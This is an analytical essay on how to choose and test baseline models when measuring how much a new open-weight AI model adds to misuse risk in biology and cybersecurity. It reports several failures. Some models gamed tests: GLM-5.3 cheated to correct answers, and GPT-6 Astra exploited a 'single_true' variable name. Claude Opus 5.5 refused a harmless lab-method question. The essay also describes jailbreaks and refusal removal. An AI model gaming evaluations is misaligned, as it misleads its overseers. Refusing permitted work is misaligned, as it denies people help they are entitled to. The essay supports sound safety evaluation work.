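Picking the wrong comparison model can change the measured uplift a lot. In the running example, 35% of people succeed with the internet and an existing open-weight model, and 45% succeed when they also have the new model. Suppose an evaluator instead picks the model that ranks first on a general index but is worse at this task. With that model, 28% succeed, and 44% succeed when they also have the new model. The evaluator would report an uplift of 16 percentage points instead of 10.

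### When a weaker model is the stronger baseline

A model's capability is useful to an attacker only if the model complies with harmful requests. The Next Web reported that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive cyber tasks and none of its biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. For someone who uses both models as supplied, GLM-5.2 is the better tool for these tasks, even though it is less capable.

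A simple calculation shows how many refusals it takes to reverse the order. Suppose a closed model scores C when it cooperates, an open-weight model that never refuses scores O, and refusals are equally likely on easy and hard tasks. The closed model is the weaker tool in practice if it refuses more than this share of the tasks:

1 − O/C

On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1, so the break-even point is 1 − 21.4/38.1, or about 44%. For GPT-5.5 it is about 47%. CAISI tested versions of the closed models without some of their safeguards, such as the filters that run alongside the model, so the scores measure what the models can do rather than what the public can get from them. Mythos Preview is an extreme case. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, explain that Anthropic gave it only to trusted cyber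 defenders, so it would not belong in most attackers' baselines.

GLM-5.2 refuses some requests but not others. In CAISI's tests, it refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for working attacks without stating a malicious purpose. In biology, it answered sensitive questions more often than the US models did, but less often than other Chinese models. An evaluator should measure refusals on the task in question, worded as a sensible attacker would word it. Anyone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own hardware can also remove its refusals, so CAISI treats its results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model.

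The same goes for closed models, because attackers can often get around refusals. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of prompts that reliably got past the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web. The calculation should therefore use the share of tasks that a model still refuses after a realistic effort to get past its safeguards. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. All five authors work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so an independent test would be useful.

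Safeguards can also block harmless work, so researchers can observe their effect without asking dangerous questions. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked six models about a laboratory method for removing human DNA from medical samples. Quick wrote the question and graded the answers. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Claude Opus 5 scored 75%, while the open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 85%.

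This was a very small comparison, with one question, one grader and nine runs. The top two scores came from open-weight models running at maximum effort, a setting the researchers did not use for Claude. At the "high" setting, which they used for every model, Kimi K3 tied with Opus 5 at 75% and the other open-weight models scored 60% to 70%. The more useful result is that Opus 5.5 refused, which made it a weaker baseline for this question than any of the open-weight models, although it is presumably more capable.

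### Who could run each model

The people the evaluator is worried about may be unable to use the best model on the list. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. At least three of these (technical sophistication, infrastructure and money) affect which models a person could run.

Size is a good first check. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives 750 billion for GLM-5.2, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives only 320 billion for GLM-5.3. At one byte per parameter, the precision at which CAISI ran GLM-5.2, the weights alone take up about 3,000, 750 and 320 gigabytes of memory, respectively. Consumer graphics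 cards typically have a few dozen gigabytes at most. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is better at cyber tasks than GLM-5.2, which it replaced, and is much easier to run.

The realistic baseline for someone with only a gaming computer is the capability of older frontier models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes the organization's August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models of up to a year earlier. A three-month gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro is weak evidence of what this person can do at home.

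Renting access to an open-weight model removes most of the hardware problem, and cost alone would stop few people. AISI estimated the cost of one long run on a simulated network at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. But a hosting company can monitor its customers and cut them off, so a rented open-weight model has some of the same drawbacks as a closed one for someone seeking to misuse it, unless they rent only computing power and install the model there.

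These differences are a good reason to keep at least two comparison models: the best open-weight model on the harmful task, and the best one that the attacker in question could run privately. If the top two scores are close, keeping both models is safer. For a cybersecurity study with a cut-off of December 3, 2026, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro should both be included until someone has tested them on the same tasks. A closed model should be included too if attackers can rely on it. The evaluator can then report the uplift over each model separately and over all of them together.

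### Common mistakes

The most common mistake may be finishing an evaluation after its baseline is outdated. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. An eight-week human trial that started in July with GLM-5.2 as its baseline would have been out of date by the time anyone analyzed the results, and would probably have overstated the uplift. Readers can spot this problem when a report gives no cut-off date, or gives one many months before publication. Repeating a human trial is rarely practical, but the evaluator can run the automated tests on the newer model and publish those scores alongside the trial.

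Overrated comparison models cause the opposite error. Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. The private benchmarks may also test different skills, so tuning might not explain the whole difference. But CAISI found a similar pattern with GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software test.

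A model can also get a high score by cheating during the test. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 did this on some tasks. A report deserves suspicion if it takes the comparison model's scores from that model's developer, uses only public benchmarks, or doesn't mention checking how the model reached its answers.

A closed comparison model can change after the study, sometimes without a change of name. bede.im describes Claude's safeguards as erratic even within a single release, blocking basic questions about DNA in the same week that they allowed a discussion of dangerous viruses' genomes. If the study's report gives only a product name, without a version or access dates, readers can't tell whether the baseline still exists. Publishing the uplift both with and without the closed model solves most of this problem, because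 the figure without it remains valid if the model disappears.

A weak comparison model inflates the measured uplift, which could benefit a developer who wants its new model to look advanced, or a critic or competitor who wants it to look dangerous. The baseline can also be too weak without any such motive. Shanghai AI Lab explained that it chose its 18 models to get a mixture of sizes, generations and types. Its five closed models were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Claude Sonnet. It did not include Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May 2025, well before the cut-off. This selection is reasonable for a broad survey, but using those five to represent the best closed models of July 2025 would set the baseline too low.

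Readers may suspect that an evaluator chose the comparison models to get a particular result if a strong model is missing without explanation, a smaller version is used in place of a developer's best model, or the comparison models are much older than the cut-off date. The evaluator can avoid this suspicion by writing down the selection rule before running any tests and publishing the full list of candidates, with the reason for each rejection.

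## Testing each model at its strongest: the gpt-oss comparison

A model's score depends on how the evaluator tests it, so even a well-chosen comparison model can give a wrong estimate of uplift. The same model can do much better if it can search the web, reason for longer, make more attempts or get extra training for the task, and it usually scores zero on any question it refuses to answer. Elicitation means bringing out the most a model can do. If the new model gets more elicitation than the existing one, part of its lead comes from the difference in testing.

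*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI handled this problem before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. The models in the comparison are now far behind the best open-weight ones, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The method is still relevant, and so is its main weakness, which is that only OpenAI's own model got the extra training.

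### How much the test conditions matter

OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes and focused its misuse testing on the larger one. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists that model's scores at different levels of reasoning effort, with and without tools. These are some of them, in percent:

| Test | Low effort, no tools | Low effort, with tools | High effort, no tools | High effort, with tools |
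|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math (AIME 2025) | 50.4 | 72.9 | 92.5 | 97.9 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 67.1 | 68.1 | 80.1 | 80.9 |
| Very hard questions in many fields (Humanity's Last Exam) | 5.2 | 9.1 | 14.9 | 19.0 |

On the math test, tools added 22.5 points at low effort but only 5.4 at high effort. On the science questions, they added about 1 point at either setting. An evaluator who gave tools to only one of the models therefore can't correct the comparison by subtracting a fixed amount.

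The number of attempts also affects a model's score. For its cybersecurity challenges, OpenAI ran each model 16 times and reported "pass@12", the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. If a model solves a challenge in one of the 16 runs, its success rate per attempt is about 6%, but its pass@12 is 75%, because 12 runs picked at random from the 16 have a 75% chance of including the successful one. Comparing one model's pass@12 with another's single-attempt score would therefore be meaningless.

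Refusals can hide a capability completely. On a set of long questions about biological threats, gpt-oss scored zero as released because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it did better than human experts. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues measured the dangerous capabilities of open-weight Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, with and without safeguards. The gap between the two measurements was wider in larger models. An evaluator who leaves refusals in place will therefore tend to underestimate a large model by more than a small one.

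Scores from different testers are also hard to compare. When Amazon (2026) introduced its open-weight model Ergo, it reported scores of 21.3% for Ergo and 5.7% for GLM-5.3 on the Terminal-Bench Science test. Amazon ran Ergo itself but took GLM-5.3's score from a public leaderboard, as it clearly noted. Some of the difference could come from how the two testers set up their models.

### Which way the error goes

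Call a model's shortfall the number of points by which its measured score falls below the best it could do. Then:

Measured lead = real lead + existing model's shortfall − new model's shortfall

In a hypothetical example, the new model can score 60 and the existing one 55, a real lead of 5 points. The evaluator works hard to bring out the new model's best performance and measures 58, but runs the existing model without tools and measures 45. The measured lead is 13 points, 8 more than the real one, because the evaluation understates the existing model's score by 10 points and the new model's by 2.

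An under-tested existing model makes the new model's uplift look too large, and an under-tested new model makes it look too small:

| Mismatch | Under-tested model | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Only the new model has web browsing or other tools | Existing | Overstated |
| The new model gets more attempts or more reasoning time | Existing | Overstated |
| The existing model refuses and the new one doesn't | Existing | Overstated |
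| Only the new model gets extra training for the task | Existing | Overstated |
| The new model refuses, but the evaluator uses a modified existing model that doesn't | New | Understated |
| The evaluator reuses prompts and tools designed for the existing model | New | Understated |
| The evaluator tests an early, weaker version of the new model | New | Understated |
| The new model saw the test questions during training | Neither, but the new model's score is too high | Overstated |
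| The existing model saw the test questions during training | Neither, but the existing model's score is too high | Understated |

If both models fall short of their best by the same amount, the measured lead of one over the other is still right. But identical conditions don't guarantee equal shortfalls. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss needs a particular message format to reach its full capability, so an evaluator who ran every model with one generic format would put gpt-oss at a disadvantage. It is usually fairer to give each model the same budget and set it up as a competent user would.

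A model that can search the web may find the answers to a published test, so OpenAI blocked sites that contained them and checked the models' browsing for signs of cheating. It also retested its earlier model o3 on one of the biology tests with a block list, so that o3 and gpt-oss would face the same restriction.

### The assumed attacker and the comparison models

OpenAI asked whether an attacker could train gpt-oss to reach the "High" level of the company's Preparedness Framework in biology or cybersecurity, and whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models. Only the second question requires a baseline of existing models, because the first concerns what gpt-oss itself can do.

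Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, relevant data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of additional training. To imitate such an attacker, they used OpenAI's most effective training methods to remove gpt-oss's refusals and raise its skill in each domain. They did not release the resulting models.

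Few attackers have those resources, but testing with them is reasonable for an open-weight release because one capable group can publish its modified version for everyone else. Tse and colleagues also recommend that developers assess an open-weight model by what a well-resourced user could get out of it, and a closed model by how it behaves with its safeguards running.

The open-weight comparison models all came from Chinese developers. OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1-0528 and added Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking when they came out partway through the study. The main closed comparison was OpenAI's own o3, which the company had already judged to be below High. OpenAI was treating a newer product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology, so o3 served as a reference point just under the threshold.

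The models did not compete on equal terms:

| Condition | gpt-oss with extra training | o3 | The three open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Removed by training | Removed for biology, and very rare in cybersecurity | Bypassed with special prompts |
| Web browsing | Yes | Yes | No, apart from some tests of DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Extra training for the task | Yes | No | No |

For biology, OpenAI used a helpful-only version of o3, which does not refuse requests. This version stood in for what an attacker might get by bypassing o3's safeguards or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. For cybersecurity, OpenAI used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

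OpenAI also tried to estimate how much browsing would help an open-weight model. It tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, instead of setting up the tools itself.

### The biology results

Most of the biology tests were proxy benchmarks about laboratory work, and only the long-form questions were explicitly about creating a biological threat. OpenAI compared the models with PhD-level scientists where it could. A score at the "80th percentile" beats 80% of those scientists.

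| Test | What it measures | Human reference score | gpt-oss with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Finding faults in published laboratory procedures (108 questions) | 54%, with a median expert score of 42% | Below both human scores and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, and within the margin of error of all three open-weight models |
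| Tacit knowledge | Hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in writing | 80% for the experts' most common answers, 63% for the 80th percentile | Between the two human scores, and about level with Kimi K2 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in 52 unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% for the 80th percentile | Below the experts and o3, but significantly above all three open-weight models |

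SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI:

| SecureBio test | What it measures | Human reference score |
|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Knowledge needed to work with certain pathogens | None given |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Knowledge of basic laboratory methods (200 questions) | None given |
| Virology Troubleshooting | Solving problems in virology experiments (101 questions without images) | 22%, on the original test with images |
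| World-class Biology | Rare expertise, in written answers (70 questions) | None given |

On average across these tests, the specially trained gpt-oss did about as well as o3. It scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. OpenAI said that the way SecureBio had connected DeepSeek's model to the web made that result less certain. OpenAI then ran its own comparisons with Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Both were competitive with the specially trained gpt-oss, and no open-weight model was consistently the best.

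On the tacit knowledge test, gpt-oss beat a strong individual expert but not the experts' most common answers, so whether it was "better than experts" depends on which human score is used. The paper describes the 54% human score on ProtocolQA as the 80th percentile, while the model card describes it as the experts' consensus. The model card gives an average human score of 40% on an older version of SecureBio's virology test and 22% on the newer one. The 22% is a poor guide to whether the experts or the models did better, because the experts' test included images and the models answered only the questions that did not need them.

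Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but did not significantly advance what was already available. The version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, states more directly that the "net new harm" from the release is limited. The abstract of the 2025 version said the results had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

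### The cybersecurity results

For cybersecurity, OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles with a hidden code to find, and five simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. It had no human scores for either. Wallace and colleagues expected that a professional could solve all the ranges and most of the puzzles.

The specially trained gpt-oss scored 3 points below o3 on the professional-level puzzles. Its training included the high school and college puzzles, so OpenAI did not report its scores on those. Any improvement from the extra training on the professional puzzles was within the margin of error. gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals for the training to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, struggling with tools and giving up too early.

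OpenAI also asked whether an attacker could make up for a weak model by trying again and again. Wallace and colleagues fitted this formula to the results:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here k is the number of attempts, p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α describes how much retries help. If α is 1, every attempt is independent. A lower value means the model tends to fail in the same way each time. With p at 10%, for example, a 75% chance of at least one success takes 14 attempts if α is 1 but 174 if α is 0.5. For gpt-oss on the professional puzzles, they estimated that reaching 75% would take 367 attempts. They thought a well-resourced attacker might be able to do this offline, but that so many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

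No model completed any of the five cyber ranges unaided. The paper implies that some succeeded when OpenAI gave them hints, whereas the model card reports that none did. The two documents report results for slightly different versions of gpt-oss, which may explain the disagreement.

A score of zero for every model is good evidence that they all lacked important skills, but it can't show which came closest to succeeding.

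A bigger gap in the cybersecurity results is that OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3, not with any open-weight model. The results therefore can't show how much gpt-oss added to what people could already download. Gpt-oss scored slightly below o3, but that doesn't answer the question, because o3 was a closed model that OpenAI could still withdraw.

### What the unequal training does to the conclusions

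Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the other open-weight models by not giving them the same training and tools. They did not have the capacity to train every comparison model.

In the formula for the measured lead, the existing models had a larger shortfall, so gpt-oss probably looked better relative to them than it really was. This weakens the claim that gpt-oss slightly advanced biological capabilities. If the same training would have added 5 points to DeepSeek R1-0528, the lead of 3 to 5 points on SecureBio's tests would disappear. Anyone who uses the study to judge how dangerous the existing open-weight models were would also underestimate the danger.

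The same asymmetry strengthens the conclusion that mattered most for the release, that gpt-oss added little to what was already available. Even with better tools and extra training, it barely beat the other models on most tests. A fairer comparison would probably have narrowed its lead.

In the same study, OpenAI also ran a more evenly matched comparison between gpt-oss as released and the other open-weight models, all without browsing. On most of the biology tests, at least one of the other models scored about as well as gpt-oss or better. This agrees with the lopsided comparison, and the two results together are more convincing than either alone.

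TroubleshootingBench is the exception, because gpt-oss was significantly better than the other open-weight models on it even before the extra training. The training therefore can't explain the whole lead, though browsing might account for some of it. This result deserves more attention than the others because the questions came from unpublished procedures, so models could not have memorized the answers.

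The argument that a lopsided test strengthens the conclusion also assumes that OpenAI got gpt-oss close to its best possible performance. Suppose that gpt-oss scores 4 points higher than its rival, but the rival scored 4 points below its best and gpt-oss scored 10 points below its own. The real lead is then 4 − 4 + 10 = 10 points, and gpt-oss adds more than the test showed.

The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI tested gpt-oss at its strongest. Letting the model answer the same biology questions many times and taking its most common answer did not help, and no other method that OpenAI tried in cybersecurity added more than 4 points. But Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why their tests might understate what gpt-oss can do, including a fairly small set of training tasks and simple tools. OpenAI had also filtered some hazardous material out of the model's training data, and an attacker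 might improve the model by training it on that material. Wallace and colleagues doubt that this would easily produce a large gain, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained on about twice as much biology-related data.

A developer without the resources to retrain every rival model could retrain only the strongest one. Comparing the new model at its best with that rival as released gives a high estimate of the new model's lead. Comparing the new model as released with the rival at its best gives a low estimate. OpenAI produced only the high estimate.

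### Noise, proxies and models that came too late

Some of the scores had margins of error several points wide, particularly in cybersecurity. For a score near 50% on SecureBio's 101-question virology test, the 95% margin is about 10 points either way. Giving both models the same questions reduces the noise in the difference between their scores, but a lead of a few points on one test is still weak evidence that one model is more capable.

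Most of the tests were harmless proxies for difficult steps in a harmful project, so high scores would not show that gpt-oss could help a novice in a laboratory. Wallace and colleagues also looked only at test scores, not at other features that might affect misuse.

One of these features is how easy a model is to run. gpt-oss fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, while DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are much larger. The assumed attacker could afford to run any of them. Someone with only one such processor had weaker alternatives, so gpt-oss may have added more for that person than the study suggests.

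SecureBio finished its tests before Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out. Including them would probably have made gpt-oss's lead even smaller. SecureBio's baseline became outdated within weeks, and OpenAI sensibly added the new models to its own tests.

OpenAI did not test what people could do with gpt-oss and another model together. An outside reviewer suggested a related calculation, in which gpt-oss would fill in for closed models wherever they refused. OpenAI declined, explaining that closed models almost never refused its harmless proxy questions, so the result would reveal little about real malicious tasks. This is a fair objection to the proposed calculation, but it doesn't address what people could do by combining models. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of open-weight releases could add up to a dangerous level even if no single one is a big step.

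### METR's review

OpenAI asked for feedback on its methods from SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In October 2025 METR published an account of its review, which it had done under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI had the right to approve the text. METR reported that this did not change its conclusions, but it did remove, at OpenAI's request, a reference to an earlier draft of the paper.

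The review was deliberately narrow. METR could recommend better elicitation or additional tests, but only if they were relevant to catastrophic risk and OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days. It read an early draft, a description of the training data and records of tests on o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained in the same way as a trial run. METR was therefore commenting mainly on the method, before the final results for gpt-oss existed. It later checked the published paper to see which recommendations OpenAI had followed:

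| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented | Urgent | Urgent and implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Additional evaluations | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

According to METR, OpenAI counted 9 of the 17 recommendations as implemented. The difference is probably the last urgent one, which METR considered only partially addressed.

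Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not yet beaten the human experts. A model's classification as High might therefore depend on that test. An early version overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI fixed it and retested them all. OpenAI also gave gpt-oss more practice on similar problems, which is a good way to find a model's highest possible score but may raise its test results more than its usefulness in a laboratory.

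OpenAI only partially addressed one recommendation, which was to explain exactly what would make a model High. It replied that it makes a holistic judgment, and later added that it sets internal thresholds for biology in advance. It did not share those thresholds with METR, so outsiders can't check the conclusion that gpt-oss stayed below High. They can more easily judge the comparison with other open-weight models, because it doesn't depend on the thresholds.

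METR did not assess gpt-oss's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the study assumed. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the result.

### Whether the benchmarks overstated gpt-oss

Soon after the release, some users argued that gpt-oss was much less capable than its scores suggested. They reported that it did worse on private and unusual tests than on well-known ones, sometimes scoring below much smaller models. They also said it made up facts so often that it would be of little use to an attacker.

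OpenAI's own figures partly support the complaint about made-up facts. Without browsing, gpt-oss gave wrong answers to 78% of the questions on a short factual test, compared with 75% for o4-mini. On questions about public figures, it was wrong 49% of the time, compared with 36% for o4-mini. OpenAI notes that smaller models tend to know less and that browsing usually reduces these errors, so these results probably overstate the problem for an attacker with internet access.

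The evidence on the private tests is harder to assess. Some outside testers may not have used the message format that gpt-oss needs, which would make their gpt-oss scores too low. Other developers may also have tuned their models to do well on popular benchmarks. If all the scores were inflated by about the same amount, the comparison between models would still hold.

If gpt-oss's scores were more inflated than its rivals', it added even less than OpenAI estimated, and the case for releasing it was stronger. But comparing the models with each other can't rule out that the tests missed skills that matter in practice, making all of them, including o3, seem less dangerous than they were.

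### Comparable tests for later releases

It is unclear which later open-weight releases, if any, have come with a comparable test. Such a test would need a version of the new model with extra training for misuse, existing open-weight models to compare it with, and a clear account of the conditions for each.

Tse and colleagues now call testing under adversarial training a necessary step before any open-weight release. They also recommend repeating the relevant tests whenever a developer significantly changes the model's training, tools or release method. As their example of research that combines such training with open and closed baselines, they cite the gpt-oss study, which was already 15 months old.

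Their framework is a joint project with Z.ai, which released GLM-5.3 in stages. Z.ai first let selected security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives a developer time to find problems while it can still withhold the weights, but does not by itself show how much a model adds to existing ones.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents a model for coding and multi-step tasks that use tools. Amazon compares Ergo with other open-weight and closed models, mainly on software engineering. Software engineering scores are weak evidence about misuse. Developers often report misuse tests in separate safety documents, so we can't tell from launch announcements alone whether either company ran one.

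Government testers have compared later open-weight models with closed ones in more detail, as CAISI and AISI did with GLM-5.2. The GLM-5.2 results came out after people had downloaded the weights, which was too late to inform the decision to release the model, but they could inform the baseline for the next one.

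## Comparing a new model with its predecessor

When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it used its closed model o3 as a reference point just below the "High" threshold. Developers make a similar comparison when they replace one of their own models with the next, and it can support this inference:

- The predecessor was below a capability threshold.
- The new model does about as well as the predecessor on the relevant tests.
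- So the new model is below the threshold too.

The developer uses the predecessor here as a reference point because it thinks it already knows where that model stands relative to a fixed threshold. An uplift calculation would instead treat the predecessor as part of an attacker's tools.

The inference works only if the first finding was sound, the tests can still show a difference between the two models, and the new model has no tool or skill that the tests miss. "About as well" also needs a definition, because even a small gain matters if the predecessor was just below the threshold. On a given test, the new model stays below if:

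Gain over the predecessor < threshold − predecessor's score

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model it released that September, gives enough figures to check this for three biology tests. The predecessor was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the threshold was "Critical", the level above High. A model reaches Critical in biology if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without human intervention.

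| What the model had to predict | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Threshold | Share of the margin used up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a gene-therapy virus assemble | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 | None |
| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 33% |
| How well newly found bat coronaviruses enter cells | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 6% |

The inference looks safe for the first and third tests. On the second, GPT-6 Astra narrowed the margin by a third in one release, so two more gains of the same size would bring a later model to the threshold. OpenAI calls all three thresholds preliminary, so the margins are rough. It also compared each score directly with the threshold, which is safer than relying only on a comparison with the predecessor.

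### Problems with the first finding

OpenAI had used three tests of biological design to look for Critical capability, but it retired two of them with GPT-6 Astra. In one, the model had to find the protein that binds to a target in each set of five. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and GPT-6 Astra 0%, both far below the 30% threshold. But OpenAI found that some interim versions had inferred from a variable name containing "single_true" that each set had only one right answer. The other retired test used older AI models' predictions as the answer key, so a model could score well by copying their mistakes.

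OpenAI replaced those tests with three new ones and ran GPT-5.6 Sol on at least two of them. If it had kept the old tests, it would have continued comparing new models with a finding that rested partly on flawed evidence. Testing the predecessor again takes extra work, but the comparison then doesn't depend on the old scores.

The threshold can also change. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. A model that was below the old threshold is a reliable reference point only if someone has checked it against the new one.

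The predecessor is sometimes ambiguous. OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 but kept the July version in two of its products, Codex and Work. A report that compares a new model with "GPT-5.6 Sol" could mean either version.

### How refusals distort the scores

A new model and its predecessor need to be tested under the same conditions, and refusals are easy to overlook when both come from the same developer. GPT-6 Astra refused noticeably more questions than earlier models on some of OpenAI's biology tests. OpenAI therefore published a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to get an upper limit on what the model can do. SecureBio instead excludes refused questions. The third column below shows estimated scores under SecureBio's method, assuming that OpenAI's first score counted every refusal as wrong.

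| Test | Refusals marked wrong | Refusals left out (estimate) | Refusals counted as correct | Threshold for High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |
| ProtocolQA | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |

On the tacit knowledge test, the scoring method determines whether the model is above or below the threshold, and it can also create an apparent change between generations. If a new model knows as much as its predecessor but refuses more often, its score will be lower with the first method and higher with OpenAI's. OpenAI attributes some very large jumps in GPT-6 Astra's reported scores mostly to safety training, not to greater capability.

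### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which model is better. Suppose a predecessor gets 96% on a 200-question test and the new model gets 97%, a difference of two questions. The margin of error on the new model's score is about 2.4 points, so its true success rate could be 99%.

A difference between 97% and 99% sounds unimportant, but it could be large on a harder test. Under the formula that CAISI used, if all the questions on a test are equally difficult, moving to harder ones divides every model's odds of success by the same number. The predecessor's odds are 96 to 4, or 24 to 1. If the harder test divides those odds by 24, the results are:

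| Model | Success rate on the easy test | Odds | Success rate on the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 96% | 24 to 1 | 50% |
| New model, if its true rate is 97% | 97% | 32 to 1 | 57% |
| New model, if its true rate is 99% | 99% | 99 to 1 | 80% |

The easy test can't show whether the new model would be 7 or 30 points ahead on the harder test. Errors in the answer key make the problem worse. If 3% of the listed answers are wrong, a score of 97% could mean that the new model answered every question correctly. If a developer keeps using this test, every later model will look about the same as the one before.

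This has already happened in cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks on known flaws, even at its lowest reasoning effort, so no successor can score higher. OpenAI suspects that memorized information inflated the score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled another known flaw and used that instead. OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch, reports that the model scored 39.0% on the rebuilt test, which leaves plenty of room to measure improvement in the next model.

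A new test can become too easy to measure further progress almost as soon as it is introduced. The GPT-6 Astra system card was the first from OpenAI to include SRE-Bench, which involves working out what a program does without its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so any successor can improve on its score by at most 0.8 percentage points.

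A test may also stop being useful well below 100%. OpenAI believes TroubleshootingBench is approaching saturation, although GPT-6 Astra scored between 48% and 63%, depending on how refusals are scored. Perhaps some of the remaining questions have disputed answers. Since the model is already above the 36.4% threshold, a higher score would not change its classification.

Average scores can miss an important improvement even when a test isn't saturated. SecureBio tests whether models can get past the checks that companies use to screen DNA orders. GPT-6 Astra averaged 72.8%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 72.6%, but it produced the first response SecureBio had seen earn full credit on both grading criteria. SecureBio's experts weren't sure that the response would work in practice. Still, an attacker may need only one good answer, so the best results are worth comparing as well as the averages.

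### New tools and skills

A developer can add capabilities to a model without changing the model much. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, from July 2025, describes a model in the same family as o3 that could also use a web browser, run code and connect to outside data sources. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although a classification based only on its close relation to o3 would have left it below High, like o3.

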